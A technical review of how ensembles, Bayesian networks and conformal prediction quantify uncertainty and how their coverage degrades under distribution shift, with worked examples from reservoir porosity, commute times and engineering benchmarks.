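The first part is the noise the networks predict, and the second is their disagreement. Suppose five networks predict porosities of 18%, 19%, 20%, 21% and 22%, each with a *σ* of 3 points. The average *σ*² is 9 and the variance of the means is 2, so the total is 11 and the standard deviation is 3.3 points. If errors follow a bell curve, the 80% range is 15.7% to 24.3%.

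Some ensembles give only the disagreement among their members. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns against treating this disagreement as the total uncertainty. In the porosity example, the disagreement alone would give a range less than half as wide.

The computation an ensemble needs grows in proportion to the number of networks, but the benefit soon levels off. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles for industrial image* (2024) reports that in the original experiments, five networks did much better than one, but using more than ten added little.

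### Dropout and Bayesian networks

Monte Carlo dropout gets an ensemble from a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 leaving it on during prediction too. The user runs the same input through the network perhaps fifty times, with different units switched off each time, and measures the spread of the answers.

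This takes little compute, but the spread depends heavily on the dropout rate *p*. In the simplest case, a prediction comes from one unit, which is off with probability *p*. When the unit is on, the software multiplies its output by 1/(1 − *p*) to keep the average the same, so the standard deviation is √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) times the prediction. With *p* = 0.1, a predicted porosity of 20% has a standard deviation of 6.7 points, whether the network was trained on ten wells or ten thousand. In a large network many such fluctuations partly cancel, but the user still has to tune *p* before the spread can be a useful measure of uncertainty.

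A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set. As in Bayesian kriging, the modeller updates a prior distribution with the data and averages the predictions over the result. For a prediction *f*(*x*) and data *D*,

*p*(*y*|*x*, *D*) = ∫ *f*(*x*) *p*(*f*|*D*) d*f*.

The exact posterior distribution over a large network's weights is impractical to compute, so researchers sample from it or approximate it with a simpler distribution, such as a separate bell curve for each weight. Far from the data, the predictions depend mainly on the prior and the architecture. A prior over a million weights is harder to justify than one for mean porosity, because few people have clear beliefs about what the weights should be.

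### Why networks may agree far from the data

Training forces the networks to roughly agree where there are data. Elsewhere their predictions can differ, which is the main argument for using disagreement as a warning. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) uses three networks this way and describes their predictions as consistent for valid inputs and conflicting for inputs outside the data.

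But nothing forces the networks to disagree there. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the disagreement in a deep ensemble comes only from randomness in training. The networks share an architecture, which limits how they can extrapolate, and are trained on the same data. If all the wells are in the best rock, every network will overestimate how good the rest is. If the commuter's log has no column for snow, five networks may all predict nearly the same drive time for the first snowy day.

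*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* recommends testing whether an ensemble's members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs before relying on their spread. Even a successful test applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar input it included.

### Several networks or one large one

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard" because of their benchmark results, but adds that their advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* whether the benefits came from diversity among the members.

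Abe and colleagues trained ensembles to classify images, then tested them on familiar images and on shifted ones, such as photographs from another collection or images with added blur or fog. The networks disagreed more about the shifted images, but each network on its own was also less sure about them. Among images about which the individual networks were equally unsure, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and shifted images. This disagreement therefore provided almost no warning beyond the networks' own probabilities.

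They also compared an ensemble of four networks with a single larger one. Both had a Brier score, a squared-error penalty for probabilities, of about 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on a shifted set. Both improved over one small network on largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the familiar set and 0.76 on the shifted one. Neither ensembles of different architectures nor networks with Monte Carlo dropout were more robust than single networks that did equally well on familiar images.

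There is a simple reason why disagreement can be a poor alarm. For squared errors,

error of the average = average error of the members − variance between the members.

In the example of five models with a shared error, the members' average squared error is 5, the variance between their predictions is 0.8, and the squared error of their average prediction is 4.2. Disagreement between the members measures how much averaging reduced the error, but not the 4.2 that remains.

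These findings are good evidence against treating disagreement as an independent warning in image classification, but they may apply less strongly to forecasts of quantities. A classifier can express uncertainty by dividing its probability between categories, whereas a network that predicts porosity learns its *σ*² from the scatter around the training data. Far from those data, *σ*² is itself an extrapolation, so disagreement may be the more useful signal. Abe and colleagues did not test this. They still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve predictions, partly because a single network that does as well can be hard to train.

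### Choosing what to vary

An ensemble gives a better range if its members make different assumptions about what is unknown. In the example with a shared error, the builders could use a different seismic interpretation for each member. If half of the shared error variance then became independent between members, the coverage of the 80% range would rise from 47% to 83%. The standard error of the average would also fall from 2.05 to 1.6.

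Each kind of variation brings in a different uncertainty:

| What differs between members | What the spread then includes | What all members still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | Chance in training | Data, inputs and architecture |
| Resampled data | Luck of the sample | Gaps and biases in the sampling |
| Inputs | Doubt about which variables matter | Variables that nobody measured |
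| Architecture or type of model | Different ways to continue a pattern | The data |
| Physics | Simplifications in one simulator | Effects missing from every simulator |
| Geological scenario | Doubt about channels, faults and layers | Scenarios that nobody thought of |

The usual way to vary the data is the bootstrap, which draws a new data set of the same size from the original, with some cases repeated and others left out. *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (2026) builds ensembles from drilling surveys this way. With four wells, each is missing from about a third of the resamples, which shows how much the forecast depends on it. But no resample can include a well in a sandstone that nobody has drilled.

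*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* compared the bootstrap with deep ensembles on several tasks and found that randomness in training mattered more than resampling the data. Together with Abe and colleagues' result for mixed architectures, this suggests that resampling the data or mixing architectures will often not be enough. The larger gains in extrapolation probably come from varying the inputs, the physics or the geological scenario.

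Menke and colleagues list geometry, rock properties, processes and scenarios as sources of uncertainty about reservoirs. They recommend that ensembles separate noise, model error and scenario uncertainty where possible. *Ranking Competing geologic interpretations via foundation-model-assisted generative hydrologic inversion* (2026) likewise stresses that varying the parameters of one geological model captures only part of the total uncertainty. In an article on Norway's Norne field, JPT's *Reservoir characterization* advises engineers to sample all the uncertain variables from the start. The smoother can adjust only the inputs that vary, so if a fault's position is fixed, the smoother will change the permeability instead.

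A practical way to find missing variation is to change one fixed assumption at a time and see how far the forecast moves. If a finer grid or another fault position moves it by more than the width of the current range, the ensemble should vary that assumption. Having separate teams build some of the members also helps, because teams make different modelling choices, as they did in SPE11.

Before updating an ensemble, engineers should check that its simulations bracket the measured data. *Ensemble-based history matching of the Edvard Grieg field using 4D seismic data* (Lorentzen, Bhakta and colleagues, 2024) includes a check of whether the prior assumptions suit the data. If every member predicts too much water, the true reservoir probably lies outside the ensemble, and the smoother can match the data only by distorting some input. Engineers learn less from a pass than from a failure, because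 different geological models can fit the same history and then give different forecasts.

### Weighting the members

Unless someone sets the weights, each scenario's weight is its share of the ensemble's members. If 80 of 100 realisations assume continuous sand, that scenario gets an 80% chance, whatever the geologists believe. It is better to assign probabilities to the scenarios first and then divide each scenario's probability among its realisations. Nearly identical scenarios should share one probability.

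Bayesian model averaging updates these probabilities by multiplying each model's probability by the probability of the observed data under that model. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and their average squared mismatches are 1.00 and 1.05 times the measurement-error variance. The better-fitting model gets 62% of the weight with 20 independent measurements and more than 99.9% with 400. But if the errors in those 400 measurements are so correlated that they contain only as much information as 20 independent ones, the weight should still be 62%. The usual calculation treats the errors as independent, so it nearly eliminates a plausible model.

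With four wells and no production, the data will hardly change the weights, but the team can test how much the weights matter. In the earlier example, geologists gave a 70% chance that the same sandstone continues. If that chance varies between 50% and 90%, the overall mean porosity ranges between 14.0% and 18.8%, while the standard deviation stays between 6.0 and 7.3 percentage points.

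## Conformal intervals and where their guarantee ends

Conformal prediction sets the width of a range from errors on held-out data instead of from the spread of an ensemble's predictions. It works with any model and doesn't assume a bell curve, but it assumes that the new case resembles the held-out cases.

### Split conformal prediction

The most common version takes four steps:

1. Split the data at random and train the model on one part.
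2. Predict every case in the other part, the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the *n* errors and take the one in position *k* = (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate.
4. For a new case, give the prediction plus or minus that error.

Suppose the commuter holds out 19 drives, and the model's errors in minutes are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 22. For a 90% range, α is 0.1 and *k* is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The 18th smallest error is 15 minutes. If the model predicts 40 minutes for tomorrow, the range is therefore 25 to 55 minutes.

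The coverage guarantee assumes that cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. If tomorrow's drive is exchangeable with the 19 held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 20. The range contains it exactly when it is one of the 18 smallest, which has probability 18/20, or 90%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the general result that, with *n* held-out cases, coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no errors tie, at most 1/(*n* + 1) higher. This holds however inaccurate the model is, because a model that makes large errors on the calibration set gets wide ranges.

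With only eight held-out drives, *k* is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There is no ninth error, so the rule treats it as infinite, and the range becomes infinite too. A range that reached the largest of the eight errors would guarantee only 89% coverage, because tomorrow's error has a one-in-nine chance of being larger than all of them. A finite 90% range needs at least nine calibration cases, an 80% range four, and a 99% range 99. A field with four wells has just enough for an 80% range, but using all four for calibration would leave none to train the model.

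### A guarantee about the average

The 90% coverage is an average over both calibration sets and new cases. With 19 calibration errors, coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, and about one set in twelve gives less than 80%. More calibration data would reduce this variation, but coverage could still be poor on the commuter's wet days even if it averaged 90% over all days.

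Requiring 90% coverage for every possible input does not solve this problem. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that a method achieving such coverage for all distributions would need ranges of infinite expected length. A log rarely contains two days with exactly the same inputs, and without further assumptions, days with different inputs provide no information about the day being predicted.

A more modest remedy is to calibrate each group separately, but each group then needs its own nine cases. *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) calibrates clusters of measuring sites separately and uses one global width for any cluster with too few calibration points. This keeps the ranges finite, but it applies the global width where there is the least data to check it.

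Another remedy is to divide each error by the standard deviation the model predicted for that case, so that the conformal step sets a multiplier instead of a width. If the 18th smallest scaled error is 2.1, each 90% range is the prediction plus or minus 2.1 predicted standard deviations. This corrects an ensemble whose ranges are too narrow by the same factor everywhere. But if the ranges are about right near the wells and far too narrow 3 kilometres away, a multiplier learned near the wells will leave the distant ranges too narrow.

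### Weighting for covariate shift

If only the mix of inputs changes, weights can restore average coverage. Tibshirani and colleagues derive them by imagining that the calibration cases and the new case have been shuffled together, then calculating the probability that case *i* is the new one.

Without a shift, every case is equally likely. With a shift, the inputs of the new case come from the density *p*_use and the others from *p*_train, so the probability is proportional to

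*p*_use(*x*ᵢ) × ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ *p*_train(*x*ⱼ) = *w*(*x*ᵢ) × ∏ⱼ *p*_train(*x*ⱼ),

where *w*(*x*) = *p*_use(*x*)/*p*_train(*x*) is the density ratio. The last product is the same for every *i*. So are the factors for the outcomes, because under covariate shift *p*(*y*|*x*) doesn't change. The probability is therefore proportional to *w*(*x*ᵢ) alone.

Each calibration error gets this probability as its weight:

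*p*ᵢ = *w*(*x*ᵢ) / [Σⱼ *w*(*x*ⱼ) + *w*(*x*)].

The new case at *x* gets the weight *p*_new = *w*(*x*) / [Σⱼ *w*(*x*ⱼ) + *w*(*x*)]. Its error is unknown, so the method assigns that weight to an infinite error. The half-width of the interval is the error at which the weights, added from the smallest error upwards, reach 1 − α. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

The calibration weights add up to 1 − *p*_new. If *p*_new is larger than α, they can't reach 1 − α, so the interval is infinite. An infinite interval amounts to abstention, so comparisons of methods should include how often it occurs as well as coverage.

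The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the weighting with two groups whose frequencies change, as those of dry and wet days do for the commuter. If the calibration set has 15 dry drives and 5 wet ones, and three in four days next winter will be wet, a dry day has a weight of 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 and a wet day 0.75/0.25 = 3. The 20 weights add up to 20. For a new wet day, *p*_new is therefore 3/23, or 13%. Because this is more than 10%, there is no finite 90% range, but there is a finite 80% one.

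With 40 drives in the same proportions, *p*_new falls to 3/43, or 7%. If the wet-day errors are the largest, the 90% range now extends to the largest error, whereas the unweighted rule would stop at the fourth largest.

Unequal weights waste data. A common rule of thumb for how much remains is the effective sample size,

*n*_eff = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ².

The 20 drives have an effective sample size of 8.6. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024), which extends the weighting from ranges to whole forecast distributions, describes the consequence of a smaller effective sample as coverage that varies more from one calibration set to the next.

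Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five inputs. They repeated the test on 5,000 random splits, and created a shift by drawing some test cases more often than others:

| Test cases | Weights | Average coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True density ratio | 90.8% |
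| Shifted | Estimated by a classifier | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more between splits for weighted intervals under a shift than for unweighted intervals without one. The smaller effective sample explains the difference, since coverage varied just as much for unweighted intervals calibrated on a random subset of *n*_eff cases.

In practice the density ratio is unknown, but the classifier that tells training inputs from new ones can estimate it. If the classifier gives a case a probability *p̂* of being new, the weight is *p̂*/(1 − *p̂*), up to a constant that cancels. A case with *p̂* = 0.75 gets a weight of 3. This requires many inputs from where the model will be used, but not their outcomes.

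In the test, the random forest sometimes gave a case a probability of exactly 1, which makes its weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. This capped the weights at 99, and the cap can stop the method from abstaining on cases unlike the training data. With 1,000 calibration cases whose weights average 1, a new case at the cap has a *p*_new of 99/1,099, or 9%, and gets a finite 90% range even if the training data contain nothing like it.

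### What weights cannot repair

The derivation requires *p*_train to be above zero wherever *p*_use is. On the first snowy day, *p*_train is zero, so the density ratio is a positive number divided by zero. The new case then gets all the weight, and the range is infinite.

Choosing different weights would not help, because a log with no snowy drives is the same whether snow adds ten minutes to a drive or three hours. Any method that uses only the log gives the same range in both cases, so a finite range such as 25 to 90 minutes would miss the actual time if snow adds three hours.

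Weights also fail when the relation between input and outcome changes. If roadworks add twenty minutes to every drive, every density ratio is still 1 and the range for a predicted 40 minutes is still 25 to 55. A drive now falls within that range only if it would have been at least five minutes faster than predicted without the roadworks. If each of the 19 errors above was equally likely to be in either direction, coverage falls from 90% to about 30%.

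Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, handle an intermediate case, where the mix of several known groups changes by an unknown amount. They train a classifier to estimate which group a new case belongs to, and weight each group's errors accordingly. They prove that this preserves coverage if the classifier's probabilities are accurate enough. The new cases must still be a mixture of the old groups, so the guarantee does not extend to snowy days if the old groups are only dry and wet days.

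### A bound on the damage

Real data are seldom exactly exchangeable, so it would help to know how much coverage a small departure can cost. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give a bound that makes no assumption about the data. The user fixes a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, for instance a lower weight for older cases. Then

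coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ *w̃*ᵢ *d*ᵢ, with *w̃*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ / (1 + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ).

Here *d*ᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the errors and the distribution that results from swapping the new case with case *i*. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no values in common. The loss of coverage is at most the weighted sum of these distances. If the cases are independent, *d*ᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distribution of case *i* and that of the new case.

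Suppose the commuter has 99 independent held-out drives. The 50 recent ones come from distributions at a distance of 0.02 from tomorrow's, and the 49 older ones from distributions at a distance of 0.2, because traffic has grown. With equal weights, the loss in coverage could be as much as 2 × (50 × 0.02 + 49 × 0.2)/100, or 21.6 percentage points, so the "90%" range has a guaranteed coverage of only 68%. If the commuter gives the older drives zero weight, the loss is at most 3.9 points and the guaranteed coverage is 86%.

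Barber and colleagues tested conformal intervals on records of electricity use in Australia. As conditions drifted, ordinary 90% intervals covered far less than 90% of outcomes for a long stretch, while giving recent data more weight kept coverage close to 90%. If there is no drift, weights fixed in advance don't reduce the guaranteed coverage, a property that density-ratio weights lack.

Suppose that in a true extrapolation every *d*ᵢ is 1. The same formula then guarantees no coverage for a finite range. Such a range requires the calibration weights *w̃*ᵢ to add up to at least 1 − α, so the guaranteed coverage is at most (1 − α) − (1 − α) = 0. Setting every weight to zero removes the loss, but the range then runs from minus infinity to infinity.

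The bound depends on the model's errors, so it may be small even when the inputs have changed a lot, provided that the model ignores the inputs that changed. But nobody can measure the distances without outcomes from the new conditions. Barber and colleagues recommend the method for users who have some prior idea of how their data drift. The bound also doesn't indicate whether coverage will be too low or too high. If errors grow more variable over time, coverage will tend to be too low.

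Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use new inputs without known outcomes to estimate the loss of coverage. A classifier scores every possible label, so the true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest. They use these limits to bound the loss, averaged over all target levels, and choose weights that make the bound small. The limits can be far apart, and a forecast of porosity or oil volume has no short list of possible values to score.

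### Spatial data

Mao, Martin and Reich (2020), in *Valid model-free spatial prediction*, show that whether spatial measurements are exchangeable depends on how people choose the locations. If they draw the measured sites and the new site at random from the same distribution, the cases are exchangeable however strongly neighbouring values are correlated, because the random draw makes every order equally probable. Companies do not choose well locations at random, so this argument does not establish exchangeability for wells.

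When the sampling is random, conformal calibration protects against a badly fitted variogram. Mao and colleagues raised and lowered each covariance parameter by 50% and computed 90% prediction intervals. Coverage varied from 83% to 95% for the ordinary kriging intervals but stayed at 89.7% for the conformal ones.

For fixed locations, Mao and colleagues give more weight to errors near the new site. An error at distance *d* gets weight exp(−*d*²/2η²), where the bandwidth η sets how quickly the weight falls. They prove that coverage approaches its target as measurements become ever denser around the new site, a condition that extrapolation does not meet.

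Suppose thirty calibration wells are all about 2,000 metres from the new site. With a bandwidth of 1,000 metres, each well has a weight of 0.14 and the new site has a weight of 1, which is 20% of the total, so the 90% range is infinite. With a bandwidth of 2,000 metres, the new site's share falls to 5% and the range is finite. The wells are equally far away in both cases, so whether the method gives a finite range depends on the bandwidth, which the user chooses.

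Jiang and Xie (2024), in *Spatial Conformal Inference through Localized Quantile Regression*, learn the weights from the data by training a second model to predict the quantiles of the error at one site from the errors at its neighbours. On about 25,000 measurements of mobile internet performance in New Mexico, their 90% ranges covered 92.6% of test cases and were 29% narrower than ranges with the same width everywhere. But the test cases were a random fifth of the data, so this is evidence about filling gaps between measurements. Coverage was also higher in the cities, where the data are denser.

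### Sequential whitening

Most spatial methods use the calibration errors only to set the interval's width, although a large error near the new site is also evidence about whether the prediction there will be too high or too low. In October 2026, Sen and Saha introduced a method that uses these errors for both purposes, in *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening*.

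Their method puts the calibration sites in any order that doesn't depend on the outcomes. It then kriges the error *r*ᵢ at each site from the errors in the training data and at the earlier calibration sites, which gives a predicted error *μ*ᵢ and a variance *ν*ᵢ. The whitened error is

*e*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ)/√*ν*ᵢ.

The new site comes last, so its prediction uses all the data. The range is *f*(*x*) + *μ*_new ± *q*√*ν*_new, where *f*(*x*) is the model's original prediction and *q* is the usual conformal quantile of the sizes of the whitened errors.

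As an example, we assume that a model's porosity errors at two neighbouring wells are 7.5 and 7.0 percentage points, and that such errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of 0.8. We ignore the training data. The first whitened error is 7.5/5 = 1.5. Given the first error, the expected error at the second well is 0.8 × 7.5 = 6.0, with a standard deviation of 5 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 3.0. The actual error is 1.0 point higher than expected, so the second whitened error is 1.0/3.0 = 0.33. The second error therefore adds little to the first as evidence of a poor model, even though both errors are large.

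If the covariance is correct and the errors have an elliptical distribution (a family that includes the multivariate bell curve), the whitened errors are exchangeable wherever the sites are. The ranking argument then gives exact coverage. This is a strong result for clustered wells, but it brings back the assumption about the covariance that conformal prediction was supposed to avoid. These are the conditions behind each method's guarantee:

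| Method | What sets the width | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| One global width or multiplier | All calibration errors equally | Measured and new sites come at random from the same distribution |
| Distance weights (Mao and colleagues) | Mostly nearby errors | Data become ever denser around the new site, and noise there is independent |
| Learned weights (Jiang and Xie) | Nearby errors, weighted by a second model | Noise behaves alike everywhere, its correlation fades with distance, and the model is accurate |
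| Sequential whitening (Sen and Saha) | All errors, after kriging | The covariance is correct and errors are elliptical |

Sen and Saha also bound the loss of coverage when the covariance is wrong, but the bound can be very loose. Suppose all 167 whitened errors (166 for calibration and one for the new site) have a variance 10% larger than the covariance model implies. Their bound for normally distributed errors is then about 45 percentage points. The actual loss is zero, because scaling every error by the same factor doesn't change the ranks.

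Their simulations are more informative. In one, the calibration sites formed a small patch far from the new sites. Kriging from the training data alone, with a global multiplier, gave 85% coverage, and whitening gave 91%. In another, the calibration sites had close neighbours in the training data and the new sites did not. All four methods compared then fell short, with 85% to 88% coverage (87% for whitening). The covariance had the right form, but small errors in its estimated range mattered more at the isolated new sites.

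The same thing happened with measurements of fine-particle pollution from 723 monitors in the United States. When Sen and Saha held out random monitors, the whitened 90% ranges covered 89.8% of them. When they held out whole states, coverage averaged 87.9%, but among the 19 states with enough monitors to check, coverage was about 98% in the best-covered third and 74% in the worst-covered third.

A diagnostic could tell these groups apart beforehand by comparing the size of the whitened errors in a region with the width of the ranges there. It predicted 77% coverage for the worst third. The diagnostic used half of each state's monitors, so it requires outcomes from the region being assessed. An undrilled part of an oil field has no outcomes, and with four wells the covariance comes mostly from assumptions. Whitening would still produce a finite 80% range there if the calibration set had at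 least four errors, but far from the wells the range's width would be the assumed standard deviation times a multiplier learned elsewhere.

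## How the methods compare as conditions move away from the training data

Every method described so far can miss its stated coverage when new cases differ from the training data. Researchers compare which methods lose the least coverage by training several on the same data and testing them on cases increasingly unlike it.

### Early tests favoured ensembles

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was one of the first large comparisons of this kind. All the tasks were classification, such as recognising images, sorting newsgroup posts by topic and predicting clicks on adverts. The team made the test data less familiar step by step. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, and replaced a growing share of the category labels in the advert data with random ones.

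The methods included ensembles of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout, approximate Bayesian networks and temperature scaling, which adjusts a single network's probabilities until they match its accuracy on held-out data. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the test data moved further from the training data. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but did worse than ensembles and dropout when the data differed more. On the advert data, the adjusted probabilities scored worse than the unadjusted ones.

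Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. On the newsgroup posts, only the ensemble consistently gave lower confidence on unfamiliar topics than on familiar ones, so its high-confidence answers were more often right. Ovadia and colleagues also tried single networks with twice as many filters, to test whether the ensembles did better only because they were larger, but this didn't help under medium or strong shift. Abe and colleagues later matched an ensemble of four with one larger network, so the evidence is mixed on whether size alone is enough.

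However, an approximate Bayesian network did best on handwritten digits, although it was hard to train on larger tasks. On the advert data, dropout overtook the ensemble once more than 60% of the labels were random.

Classification is also an easier test than predicting a quantity. A classifier can express complete ignorance by assigning equal probability to every class on a fixed list, but a quantity can lie any distance outside the range a model predicts.

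### Predicting quantities from images

In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) tested methods for predicting quantities, such as the number of cells in a microscope image. They first calibrated each method's prediction ranges on held-out images similar to the training data, so that exactly 90% of the true values fell inside the ranges.

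Coverage stayed close to 90% when the test images were similar to the training images. When the ensemble was trained on images with 50 to 150 cells and tested on images with 1 to 200, its coverage fell to 59%. If the test counts were spread evenly, about half the test images had counts within the training range. If the predicted ranges still covered 90% of those, they covered only about 28% of the rest.

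On six sets of real images, none of the five methods that always give a range reached 90% coverage. Coverage was 82–89% on the two sets with the mildest shifts and 60–80% for the volume of the heart's left ventricle, where the training images showed contracted hearts and the test images showed relaxed ones. Ensembles did best overall but were still overconfident.

### Engineering data at three grades of shift

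These image sets had at least 6,500 training examples each, far more than most engineers have. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 methods on seven public engineering data sets, training on at most 3,000 cases. They asked for 95% ranges at three grades of shift:

1. **No shift.** A random split decides which cases are for training and which for testing.
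2. **Soft shift.** Training and test cases overlap, but most of the test cases come from one end of a chosen variable. For a power plant, an hour one standard deviation hotter than average has an 18% chance of being a training case, and an hour one standard deviation cooler has an 82% chance.
3. **Hard shift.** The test cases come from conditions with little or no presence in the training data.

The table shows the hard shift for each data set. The error growth is relative to no shift and is the median across the 11 methods that always give a finite range. The last column is for the weighted conformal method, which can abstain.

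| Quantity predicted | Training cases | Test cases | Error growth | Weighted method abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-plant output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% | 1.4× | 95% |
| Remaining life of a jet engine | One type of fault | A second type as well | 1.4× | 37% |
| Carbon monoxide in street air | Before December | From December | 2× | 68% |
| Concrete strength | Up to 28 days old | Older | 3.6× | 97% |
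| Heating needs of a building | Up to 25% glazing | 40% glazing | 5.6× | 100% |
| Wear of a ship's turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24–27 knots | 14× | 100% |
| Drag on a yacht's hull | Lower speeds | Higher speeds | 70× | 100% |

The shifts for the jet engines and the street air are conditional, and the other five are extrapolations without overlap.

Here is the average coverage over the seven data sets for nine of the methods. Width is a percentage of the full range of outcomes.

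| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Gaussian process, conformal | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 31% |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 55% | 26% |
| Boosted trees, bell curve | 88% | 81% | 40% | 15% |
| Boosted trees, constant conformal width | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
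| Boosted trees, conformal quantiles | 96% | 91% | 56% | 31% |
| The same, weighted | 96% | 95% | 88% of cases answered | 36% |

A quantile forest takes its range from the outcomes of similar training cases. The conformal quantile method trains boosted trees to predict the two ends of the range, then widens it based on the trees' errors on held-out cases.

Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always give a finite range covered 40% to 75% of outcomes on average, against a target of 95%. Even the 75% figure overstates performance, because it averages ranges that were far too wide with others that were far too narrow. The conformal Gaussian process covered every concrete specimen but only 32% of the yacht cases.

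Under soft shift, coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average for most methods. The deep ensemble's intervals covered 91% of outcomes overall and 81% in its worst subgroup. For the conformal Gaussian process and the weighted method, the gap was only about four points, because their interval widths adjust to the shift.

Methods lost more coverage where their errors grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Average coverage was 46% on the five extrapolations and 81% on the two conditional shifts. Lawal and colleagues conclude that the type of hard shift matters more than the method. But both conditional shifts were mild, at most doubling the errors. A larger change in the relation between inputs and outputs could reduce coverage as much as any extrapolation.

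No method had the best interval score on more than two of the seven data sets. A statistical test found no consistent difference in the rankings, but with only seven data sets it could easily miss a real one. The Gaussian processes had the highest average coverage under hard shift but the lowest on street air, at 71–72%.

### Why the ranges miss

The building data come from a simulator in which buildings with more glazing need more heating. The models were trained only on buildings with up to 25% glazing, then tested beyond that range. At 40% glazing, the average heating need is 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre.

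The quantile forest and the conformal quantile method both predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25% glazing. Both use trees, so their predictions and ranges stayed constant beyond the edge of the training data while the true value rose. Coverage was 2–4% for every tree-based method. Conformal calibration couldn't help because it widened the ranges by an amount learned from data where they were in the right place. On the yacht data, where drag rises steeply with speed, coverage was 0% for every tree-based method.

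The Gaussian process predicted 21.9, which is even farther off, because it had begun to return to its prior mean. Its range also widened, as a kriging range does far from the wells. How much it widens depends on the covariance function, which machine-learning researchers call the kernel. On the ship's turbine, the default kernel gave 100% coverage, but its ranges were useless because they were twice as wide as the full range of outcomes. Tuning led to rougher kernels, and coverage fell to 80%. On the buildings, tuning instead raised coverage from 8% to 48%. We can't tell from the training data which kernel is right far from that data.

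The deep ensemble continued the upward trend and predicted 24.5, the closest of the three. Across the data sets, its ranges were generally wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. The correlation was about 0.2 for tree methods that predict quantiles and about zero for conformal ranges of constant width. But the ensemble's ranges were too narrow overall and covered 60% of the true values. If its errors followed a bell curve centred on the prediction, the ranges would have to be about 2.3 times as wide to cover 95%.

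This supports the idea that an ensemble's spread is a more useful warning when the networks predict quantities than Abe and colleagues found it to be when they predict image classes. The support is partial because the ranges combine the disagreement between networks with the noise each network predicts, and Lawal and colleagues did not separate the two.

They also did not test whether a multiplier fitted on the training data would make the ensemble's ranges wide enough. The results of Gustafsson and colleagues are discouraging because they had already calibrated their ensembles on familiar images, although they adjusted the ranges by a fixed amount rather than a multiplier.

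Continuing a trend can also produce large errors. Averaged over all seven data sets, the ensemble's errors under hard shift were about twice those of the tree methods, probably because a trend can run far past the truth, while the trees' frozen predictions stay among the values in the training data. The constant-width conformal method had the smallest errors, but its intervals covered only 48% of outcomes.

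### When a method can abstain

The weighted conformal method abstained on 85% of hard-shift cases on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolations, where abstaining is the right response. It still gave ranges for about 3% of the older concrete specimens, roughly eight in each run, and only 67% of those ranges contained the outcome.

It answered 63% of the jet-engine cases with 97% coverage, and 32% of the street-air cases with 95% coverage. Nothing guaranteed these results, because both shifts are conditional.

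The method also abstained often under soft shift, where its guarantee should hold if the weights are right. It abstained on 76% of the yacht cases, 54% of the buildings and 26% of the concrete specimens, where the effective calibration samples were only 7, 12 and 38 cases. In the four data sets with effective samples of more than 120 cases, it abstained on at most 1%.

Lawal and colleagues created the soft shift in six data sets themselves, so they knew the exact weights for those sets. The method abstained on 28% of cases with the exact weights and 26% with estimated ones. Better estimates would therefore not have reduced abstention, but more calibration data probably would have.

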